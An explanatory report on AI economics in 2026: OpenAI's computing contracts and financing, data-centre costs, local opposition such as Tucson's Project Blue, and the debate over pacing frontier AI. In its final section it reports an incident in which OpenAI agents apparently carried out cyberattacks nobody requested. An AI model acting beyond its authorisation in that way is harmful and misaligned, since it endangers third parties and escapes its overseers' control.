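When ideas and code become plentiful, the computing to test them becomes the scarcer input. If a laboratory has enough computing for 100 serious experiments a year and one idea in ten works, it gets ten improvements. If AI gives it ten times as many ideas of the same quality, it still gets ten. If a researcher can pick ideas that work one time in five, it gets 20 from the same chips. Good judgement substitutes for computing in a way that more code does not, which is another reason a few researchers can command extraordinary pay while AI takes over much of the programming. An AI system that learned to choose as well as they do would weaken their bargaining position.

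Checking has become expensive too, because models already solve most of the easy training tasks with checkable answers. According to Kan and colleagues, Mechanize, which makes training tasks, pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week, or about $8,000 in pay per task. AI can draft marking schemes from recordings of people at work, but experts still have to review them and decide how much each criterion counts.

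Demand for this work grew quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, experts spent 2.5 million hours on the platform of Mercor, one of the largest suppliers. That is equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. At the recent average rate of about $100 an hour, Mercor was paying them roughly $2.8 million a day, almost twice as much as in October 2025. Meta has moved about 3,000 of its own engineers to making tasks and has begun recording employees' screens to collect examples of real work. After some employees objected, it strengthened the privacy rules and let them pause the recording for half an hour.

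## How OpenAI's computing contracts are financed

AI developers spend far more on computing than on researchers, and few earn enough to pay for it. OpenAI has signed contracts for about $730 billion of computing but expected its 2026 revenue to be about $36 billion. Investors, lenders and its own suppliers have to cover the shortfall unless and until its revenue catches up.

### Plans, letters of intent and contracts

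OpenAI's largest signed contract is with Oracle, for $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). It grew out of Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The contract and the plan overlap, so adding their values counts some data centres twice. Several other well-known deals began as statements of intent, which either side could drop. The terms below come mostly from the companies' own announcements.

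| Partner | Size and term | Kind of agreement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years | investment plan | first site, in Abilene, Texas, nearly complete |
| Oracle | $300 billion over five years | contract | Oracle says it has the money to build |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, term not public | contract | in force |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, plus $100 billion over eight | contract | in force |
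| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts, with up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | letter of intent | Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares instead |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts over several years | contract | first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | term sheet for the racks | first jointly developed chip unveiled |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's count of signed computing contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $688 billion of that, and two smaller suppliers, CoreWeave and Cerebras, for the other $42.4 billion. The total includes nothing for OpenAI's deals with AMD and Broadcom, which specify gigawatts and do not have a public price for the chips.

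It is not publicly known whether OpenAI can cancel any of the $688 billion in contracts, because it has published no stock-market filing and its suppliers' documents do not cover the question. Anthropic's total is smaller, but its filings are clearer about its obligations. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing.

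Some terms have already changed. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI reportedly dropped a plan to extend the Abilene site, though work on the original buildings continued.

### The bill and the revenue

In July 2026 OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That is an average of $171 billion a year, almost five times its expected revenue for 2026. Payments will probably start lower and rise as data centres open, but the Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year.

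The July figure was 43% above the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI had given investors in February, although the two may not cover exactly the same costs. Many people had seen the February figure as a retreat, because Sam Altman had spoken in November 2025 of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. By July, planned spending was back to nearly that yearly rate.

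OpenAI's reported revenue also depends on the accounting method. In September the press reported annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $70 billion. The figure was $50 billion under OpenAI's normal accounting, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI had given investors the higher number to make comparison with Anthropic easier. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI records $80 of revenue for certain sales of this kind. Both methods are legal and leave the company with $80.

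OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. To reach that from $36 billion, it would have to grow by 77% a year for four years. Its annualised revenue grew by 77% in the year to September 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). But growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and at that rate OpenAI would have to add about $150 billion of revenue in 2030 alone.

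Even if it meets these targets, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in over the five years, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. Stan points out that planned spending can rise while the cash shortfall falls, because partners pay for much of the construction.

### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of money for computing is profit from an existing business. The five largest American spenders, which planned almost $700 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, rely on it heavily. By August, Nvidia was telling analysts to expect nearly $800 billion from the top five hyperscalers in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Statementdog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia's 2026 figure averages $160 billion per company, slightly less than OpenAI plans to spend in an average year, but these companies have advertising, shopping and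 software businesses to pay for it. Even they are reaching the limit of what they can fund this way. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together generated roughly $550 billion of cash from operations in their last full financial years before 2026.

OpenAI has no such surplus. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It has mostly sold shares instead, including $122 billion worth in a round that closed in March 2026. Selling shares suits a company with uncertain income because it doesn't have to repay the buyers, but it leaves existing owners with a smaller share of the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, raising $20 billion would give new shareholders 1.6% of the company. Raising the whole $278 billion would give them 18% at that valuation, or 31% at half of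 it.

Issuing bonds doesn't change who owns a company, but the company must pay interest and repay the debt however badly its business does. Lenders therefore prefer companies with steady income, which is why Oracle does much of the borrowing for OpenAI's data centres. Oracle raised $20 billion in November 2026, about half in shares and half in debt, according to *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026).

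A company with weaker credit can offer its chips as security. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents AI chips to OpenAI, borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. If it stopped paying, the lenders could take its H100 chips and the income from its customers' contracts. Chips are risky security because they lose value quickly. If a borrower still owes $7 billion on chips that cost $10 billion but would now sell for $5 billion, selling them would leave the lenders $2 billion short.

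Another method is to set up a separate company that owns the data centre and borrows against the rent it expects to receive. The AI company's accounts then show a lease instead of a large construction loan. In October 2025 Meta arranged $27 billion this way for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl owning 80% of the venture. OpenAI often buys computing from a company that itself leases the data centre. At Abilene, a venture between Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe owns the site, Oracle leases it and fills it with chips, and OpenAI buys computing from Oracle.

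Suppliers can also invest in their customers. Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. It could sell them to help pay for the chips, in which case AMD's other shareholders would bear part of the cost.

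Critics call such deals circular because the seller's money comes back as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, and Nvidia has in effect exchanged them for $10 billion of shares. If Nvidia has chips to spare, the shares cost it only that $2.5 billion, but in a shortage they cost it the $10 billion in cash that another customer would have paid. The investment is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia lacks other buyers, but it makes Nvidia's sales look better than the customer's own income would justify.

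Nvidia also lends indirectly by waiting longer to be paid. Tunguz (2026) notes that Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 in the previous quarter. Nvidia attributes the increase to large agreements with customers that have good credit ratings, so it isn't a sign that weak customers were paying late.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre has to earn

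The best recent evidence on costs is Nvidia's estimate for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing for OpenAI. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Nvidia estimates that each generation of its equipment there could cost $150 billion to $200 billion. If that covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, the cost is $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. In August 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion in all, including about $35 billion for Nvidia, which leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for land, buildings, power equipment and cooling.

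A reasonable example is therefore $40 billion for chips, including the networking and servers sold with them, and $20 billion for everything else. Chips make up two-thirds of the $60 billion. The yearly payment that recovers a cost C over n years, with a return of r on the money still outstanding, is

**yearly payment = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

OpenAI's leases in Ohio last 20 years, so 20 years is a fair guess for the life of the building. The assumed return is 10%, which is more than the interest a safe borrower pays and less than the return most investors in a young company want. Using a gigawatt of power all year costs $0.7 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average price for American industry in 2024.

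| Life of the chips | Chips, $ billion a year | Building and electricity | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 5 years | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 7 years | 8 | 3 | 11 |

These totals exclude repairs and staff at the site, and everything an AI developer spends on research, salaries and sales. They are also calculated as if customers rent the whole site from its first day. A site that was half empty for its first year would need higher revenue later to make up the shortfall.

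The main uncertainty is how long the chips will remain useful, which depends on the market as much as on the hardware. Customers have been willing to renew H100 leases at up to twice the original price, which suggests a useful life of well over three years. But old chips are valuable partly because new ones are scarce. If demand fell, the owner would lose rental income and the chips' useful life would shorten at the same time.

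### Who would lose if demand disappointed

OpenAI's plan depends heavily on growth. If its revenue rose smoothly from $36 billion to $350 billion, it would take in about $760 billion over the five years. If revenue instead grew 40% a year, still very fast for a company of its size, it would reach $138 billion in 2030 and total $394 billion over the five years. If spending did not change, the cash shortfall would grow from $278 billion to about $644 billion. OpenAI would cut some of that spending, since it would need fewer chips to serve fewer customers. How much it could cut depends on cancellation terms that it has not published.

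OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, would lose first. Companies that had built for OpenAI would lose next if they could not find another tenant at the same price.

Oracle is the most exposed of these because its obligations last longer than its income from OpenAI. In December 2025 it reported $248 billion of lease payments still to begin, mostly on terms of 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract lasts five. If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings for another decade or more. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil the contract, but this funding does not ensure that OpenAI can pay. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

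Large customers do leave when their contracts allow it. Microsoft declined to renew a deal to rent AI computing from Oracle and has been switching off that capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Oracle could rent the machines to another customer while chips are scarce, but it might have to accept a much lower price in a glut.

Microsoft could absorb a loss more easily than Oracle, though its AI business also relies on OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6 billion. That is close to the midpoint between OpenAI's own revenues for 2025 and 2026, so OpenAI may have paid Microsoft about as much as it took in from all its customers over those twelve months. *"Around 70%" of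 Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%.

Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent in Ohio if OpenAI does not pay. The guarantee takes effect in stages, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays. It helps SB Energy borrow at a lower rate because lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. If OpenAI failed, however, Nvidia would lose a customer and the value of its OpenAI shares while also having to pay part of the rent.

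Lenders would be the next to lose money. Banks arranged about $38 billion of loans for Vantage, which is building data centres for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle's leases back these loans, so the banks are fairly safe as long as Oracle can pay. Chip-backed loans to smaller cloud companies are riskier because both the borrower's income and the value of the chips depend on demand for AI.

### Buying a place in the queue

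Buyers with more money can secure more of the existing supply of wafers, but they cannot increase the total until factories add capacity. A buyer can persuade a cautious supplier to expand by signing a binding order for several years of output. The buyer then takes on the risk of a glut and usually gets the output.

Nvidia has made supply commitments on a scale no other chip designer has matched. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because Nvidia had reserved memory, and reached $390 billion in the next quarter, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. In November, Nvidia also announced agreements to support extra production with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make the substrates under its chips.

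The larger total of $540 billion that Shilov reports also covers promises to customers and partners. Nvidia's July accounts show what these probably are.

| Nvidia's commitments in July 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | 279 |
| Cloud services for its own research | 29 |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies | 36 |
| Data-centre leases, for itself and for others | 45 |
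| Investments in other companies | 25 |
| Its own equipment and buildings | 8 |
| Total without guarantees | 422 |
| Guarantees of other companies' rent, including Ohio | up to 108.5 |

Excluding supplies and guarantees, Nvidia's total was $143 billion in July. Subtracting $390 billion for supplies from the November total of $540 billion leaves $150 billion, about the same as in July, so the November total almost certainly leaves out the guarantees. With them, Nvidia would have had close to $650 billion at stake.

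Nvidia's gross margin implies that its products cost about $29 billion to make in the quarter to October. At that rate, its $390 billion of supply commitments would last more than three years, or less time if sales kept growing. A company can promise this much only if suppliers trust it to pay, and Nvidia's net profit of $65.3 billion that quarter gave them reason to. A start-up with an equally good chip could not make a comparable promise and would have to wait for whatever capacity remained.

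These orders could also make a future glut worse. If demand fell, Nvidia would have to take components it could not use or pay to get out of the contracts. Suppliers would be left with factories they had built because Nvidia's orders made the investment look safe.

### Whether capital is the next limit

By late 2026 OpenAI was having trouble raising money. It had received about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion round by early November and was still missing the rest on 2 December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). It had also postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. Yet Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its own listing that autumn. One reason for the difference, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), is that OpenAI's operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic's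 listing showed that investors still had money for AI developers, but they were choosing between them, with Anthropic's published accounts as a standard of comparison.

Investors also worried in October about interest rates. In the one-gigawatt example with five-year chips, raising the required return from 10% to 11% adds about $0.4 billion, or 3%, to the revenue needed each year. Shortening the chips' life to three years adds more than $5 billion. Misjudging demand or chip life would therefore cost much more than a rise in rates, though higher rates would also do harm indirectly by lowering share prices and making lenders more selective.

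Nvidia's filings contain stronger evidence that capital is getting tighter. The company says that many AI clouds and developers are growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". Nvidia has an incentive to present its customers as reliable, which makes this admission more credible. In the quarter to July, its data-centre sales grew by 13% to hyperscalers and by 25% to other customers. If that continues, a growing share of its chips will go to buyers with less cash. Fortune reports that Nvidia is working with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from other investors.

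TSMC's October forecast, which it made after checking its customers' finances, supports the opposite view. It is good evidence that demand will exceed supply in the near future, but weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029. TSMC's biggest direct customers include Nvidia and Apple, which can certainly pay. The doubtful debts are further down the supply chain, among companies whose ability to pay depends on future sales of AI services or on Nvidia's guarantees.

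Capital was therefore limiting particular companies at the end of 2026, while chips and memory still limited the industry. If OpenAI had cancelled an order, another buyer would probably have taken the chips. That would change if many buyers ran short of money at once, and the revenue they need is growing quickly. If the hyperscalers spent all of the $1.3 trillion expected for 2027 on data centres like the one in the example, with chips that last five years, those sites would need about $295 billion of revenue a year. That is almost six times OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026, and spending in 2028 would require further revenue.

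## Local opposition to data centres

Even a company with enough money and chips usually needs local permission to build a data centre in the United States. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a $3.6 billion data centre called Project Blue, but the project is now under construction on its original site, just outside the city. In November 2026 American voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on the issue.

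### How an industry loses consent

Social legitimacy is the public and institutional acceptance that lets an industry obtain permits, favourable law and cooperation. It differs from popularity, because people often dislike airports but still let companies build them, and a popular industry can be refused permission for a badly placed project.

The most direct result of losing public consent is a refused permit. If a council votes against a rezoning or a water connection, the project stops at that site, but the developer can often build elsewhere. A restrictive law is harder to avoid because it covers every such project in a town or state.

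People can also withhold help that no law requires them to give. Workers can refuse to build a system, customers can leave, and authors can refuse to license their books. These refusals do serious damage only when the developer has no good substitute. In July 2026 a recycling firm stopped supplying water to Project Blue's construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*), but the builders carried on.

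### Project Blue

Beale Infrastructure, a developer based in San Francisco, planned a data centre campus on 290 acres near the Pima County Fairgrounds. In June 2025 the county agreed to sell it the land on condition that Tucson annexed the site, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, an information page for residents. Annexation would have given the campus access to city water.

Beale promised that the project would be "net water positive", meaning it would pay for conservation or new supplies that more than replaced the water it used. Beale also offered $100 million to expand the city's network for reclaimed water (treated wastewater), according to New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*.

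Residents had trouble judging the offer because officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. The public did not know who would use the data centre until July 2025, when the news site AZ Luminaria found Amazon Web Services named in a 2023 county memo. Developers want secrecy so that landowners don't raise their prices and rivals don't learn their plans. But secrecy also means that residents hear about a project only after officials have negotiated most of it, and they have reason to wonder whether there is more they haven't been told.

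Objections centred on water, secrecy and how little the community would gain, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). Electricity use was another common complaint. On 6 August 2025 the council voted to end negotiations and drop the annexation. The No Desert Data Center Coalition (2025), which had organised much of the opposition, credited the result to the thousands of residents who had turned out against the project.

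The council's vote against Project Blue did not cancel it. Councilwoman Nikki Lee had warned the day before that refusing the project "removes us from the process entirely and places that responsibility elsewhere". Mayor Regina Romero told the council that it could still go ahead on land outside the city's control, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson council blocks Amazon data center after public outcry*. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services would say only that it had carried out "standard due diligence processes" in Arizona.

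Beale Infrastructure cancelled the reclaimed-water expansion but kept the site and changed the design, saying that other cooling systems could work with very little water. In December 2025 Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract to supply the project with 286 megawatts. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that by autumn 2026 Beale had cleared the land and drilled wells, and that the company said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028.

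The original design needed an estimated 285 million gallons of water a year, about nine times the 31 million gallons a year that the new wells are permitted to pump. Residents who cared most about total water use therefore gained something from the vote. However, Beale had pledged to use reclaimed water, and the wells pump groundwater. Cooling with less water also usually takes more electricity. The city lost the $100 million investment and most of its influence over the project.

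The next month, Pima County set a time limit on new non-disclosure agreements. Older agreements stayed secret because the county's lawyers reportedly concluded that it could not amend them. One covered another proposed data centre, near the town of Sahuarita, according to *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026). County staff had been evaluating a 160-acre proposal there for months under the name Project Gravel, according to public records cited in *What is Project Gravel?* (Ferguson, 2026).

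### Complaints about the building and objections to AI

Someone who opposes a data centre may object to its effects on the neighbourhood, to AI itself, or to both. A developer can reduce noise or water use, but no change to the building will satisfy a person who thinks AI will take their job. Polls help to distinguish objections to local effects from objections to AI.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
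|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Heatmap Pro, August 2025 | 3,741 registered voters | Would you support or oppose a data centre near your home? | 44% support, 42% oppose |
| Pew, January 2026 | 8,512 American adults | Are data centres mostly good or mostly bad for each of these? | 39% bad for the environment, 38% bad for home energy costs, 25% good for local jobs |
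| Gallup, March 2026 | about 1,000 American adults | Do you favour or oppose building data centres for AI in your area? | 71% oppose, 27% favour |

The table paraphrases the poll questions, which were worded differently. Opposition to a nearby data centre appears to have risen from 42% to 71% in seven months, but the first figure comes from Heatmap Pro, which asked only about a data centre, and the second from Gallup, which mentioned AI. Some people who would accept a data centre may object once they know it is for AI. The samples also differed, so the real increase could be much smaller than 29 points.

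Many people have no firm view about the local effects of data centres. In Pew's January survey, fewer than half thought they were bad for the environment or for bills, though far fewer thought they were good for either. Opinion could still shift considerably in either direction as people experience living near a data centre.

Campaigns against particular projects have relied mostly on local complaints. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes many of the November votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and adds that Black environmental organisers had fought similar battles for years. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The rule is based on scale rather than on AI, so a car factory of that size would also need a vote.

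Local complaints may be partly tactical. A planning board can reject a data centre for its noise or water use, but it usually cannot reject one because residents fear that AI will cause unemployment. Opponents of AI therefore have good reason to focus on noise and water at a hearing, and their opposition may continue even if the developer fixes those problems.

### Maine's moratorium and the November votes

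In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. The bill would have stopped new ones above 20 megawatts until November 2027 while the state studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a $550 million data centre planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which needed the jobs. Supporters lacked the votes to override the veto.

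Three Maine communities adopted six-month moratoriums in November. Maine law normally limits local moratoriums to 180 days, though towns can extend them. A pause of that length gives officials time to write zoning rules, and a developer who plans to spend three years building can usually wait it out. Voters elsewhere often approved stricter measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

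| Measures on 3 November 2026 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large sites only | 12 | approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | approved |
| Advisory votes against data centres | 2 | approved |
| Advisory votes in favour of data centres | 7 | defeated |
| Rezonings and other steps towards particular projects | 6 | defeated |
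| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | defeated |

Harwood was the only place where voters turned down a limit. The side that wanted limits had won each of six local votes earlier in the year. Two more data-centre measures were due in Clarksville, Arkansas, in December, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

Questions reach the ballot mostly where a project has already caused a dispute, and Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the 41, so these results don't show that 98% of American towns would reject a data centre. Nine of the votes were only advisory. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and about 19,500 municipalities, so developers have many other places to try.

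### Counting blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In its next report, it estimated that $98 billion of projects had been blocked or delayed in about three months, from late March to June 2025.

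The rise probably reflects stronger opposition, but it also reflects how the totals are calculated. They include the full announced value of each project, so a short delay to a $10 billion campus adds as much as the loss of ten $1 billion ones. A few very large projects can change the result. A company that earns money by studying risks also has some interest in showing that they are large.

Announced values are also hard to compare, because some developers may include everything while others leave out part of the site. Project Blue's $3.6 billion probably covers only the buildings and some of the equipment. At $60 billion a gigawatt, a reasonable figure for a complete site, its 286 megawatts of AI computing would cost about $17 billion, or nearly $6 billion without the chips.

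Counts of blocked projects also depend on when they are made. A tracker could reasonably have classified Project Blue as blocked in August 2025, but a year later Beale was building it. Measuring how much capacity opposition has removed would require following each project for several years and checking whether the developer built the same capacity elsewhere.

In a narrower count, Heatmap Pro, which sells developers data on local opposition, found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after such opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together, the projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Cancellations are better evidence than delays, but opposition may not have been the only cause. A developer with no tenant or no grid connection may also prefer to blame local opposition.

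### What developers offer

Beale Infrastructure's *Project Blue* (2025), presented to residents at a public meeting two days before the Tucson vote, listed tax revenue first among the benefits of data centres, followed by well-paid local jobs and light traffic. The first phase would have brought the city $10 million a year, according to Murphy, who covered the vote for the Arizona trade publication AZBEX. That is about $18 for each of Tucson's roughly 540,000 residents. The money would help the city's budget, but few people would accept a serious loss of water for it.

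Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them, largely on the computers inside. Other governments forgo much of this revenue. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, according to research by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A state can lose money from such an exemption even if the town hosting the data centre gains.

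Jobs are a weaker argument for data centres. Project Blue's developer promised 3,000 construction jobs but only 180 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $20 million invested. TSMC's original plan for Arizona included one for every $7.5 million. Construction work matters to the electricians who get it, but many may come from elsewhere and leave when it ends.

Developers can also sign a community-benefit agreement, a contract to pay for things such as parks, training or water pipes. Such an agreement is most valuable when residents can enforce it after the developer has its permit. Voters in Perry, Ohio, apparently wanted more than promises, and their November measure requires developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

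Data centre companies usually offer to cover the electricity costs they create. In March 2026 several of the largest AI and cloud companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. Whether this protects households depends on how a utility divides its costs among customers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If the utility spreads its fixed costs evenly over all sales, households will pay more per kilowatt-hour if serving the data centre adds more than $200 million a year to those costs.

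| Extra fixed cost of serving the data centre | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour if everyone shares it |
|---|---|
| $100 million a year | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million a year | 10 cents |
| $400 million a year | 11.7 cents |

A new customer can lower everyone else's bills if the grid has spare capacity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states with faster growth in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. But if the utility has to build a lot, other customers pay more unless the data centre covers the extra $400 million.

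Even then, data centres can raise household bills through the wholesale market. A data centre may pay the full price for power from an existing plant, but other buyers then have to compete for what remains. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving generating capacity for one year. Some residents' fears about bills are therefore reasonable even when the developer keeps its promise.

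### The 2026 midterms

Data centres became a national issue in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

Texas may matter most, because several of the largest AI sites are there. Ruddock reports that the state's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the sales-tax exemption for data centres. If they persuaded the state legislature to act, that could affect AI companies much more than a ban in a small Ohio town would.

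The election is not good evidence of a mandate against AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the policy publication Transformer, judged that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won widely, so many opponents of data centres won too. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring stronger safety rules did well. It thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

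A national halt to construction is unlikely while Trump is president. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in 2026, but it has not become law. At a meeting with AI executives in September, Trump backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). But the federal government does not control most local zoning, so local governments such as Tucson's can still vote against projects despite his support.

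### The argument over slowing frontier AI

A separate campaign in 2026 concerned how quickly developers should make their best models more capable. It is usually called "pacing the frontier", after the title of an open letter from July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown or specify a pace.

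Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres led earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman has now said that OpenAI helped to shape the letter's wording. The signatories have not withdrawn their labour, but skilled researchers are scarce enough for their objections to carry more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

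In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more detailed plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make progress too fast to control. And in an incident that summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

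1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

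Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could help the leader keep its position, which is a good reason to have someone else set the limits but doesn't show that the risks aren't real.

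*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

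Supporters of pacing had not agreed on a mechanism. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined it as controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, suggested capping the computing that laboratories use for research while letting them continue to sell their existing models. He argued that the United States could accept such a cap because it had about nine times as much AI computing as China, a more durable advantage than a lead of a few months in research.

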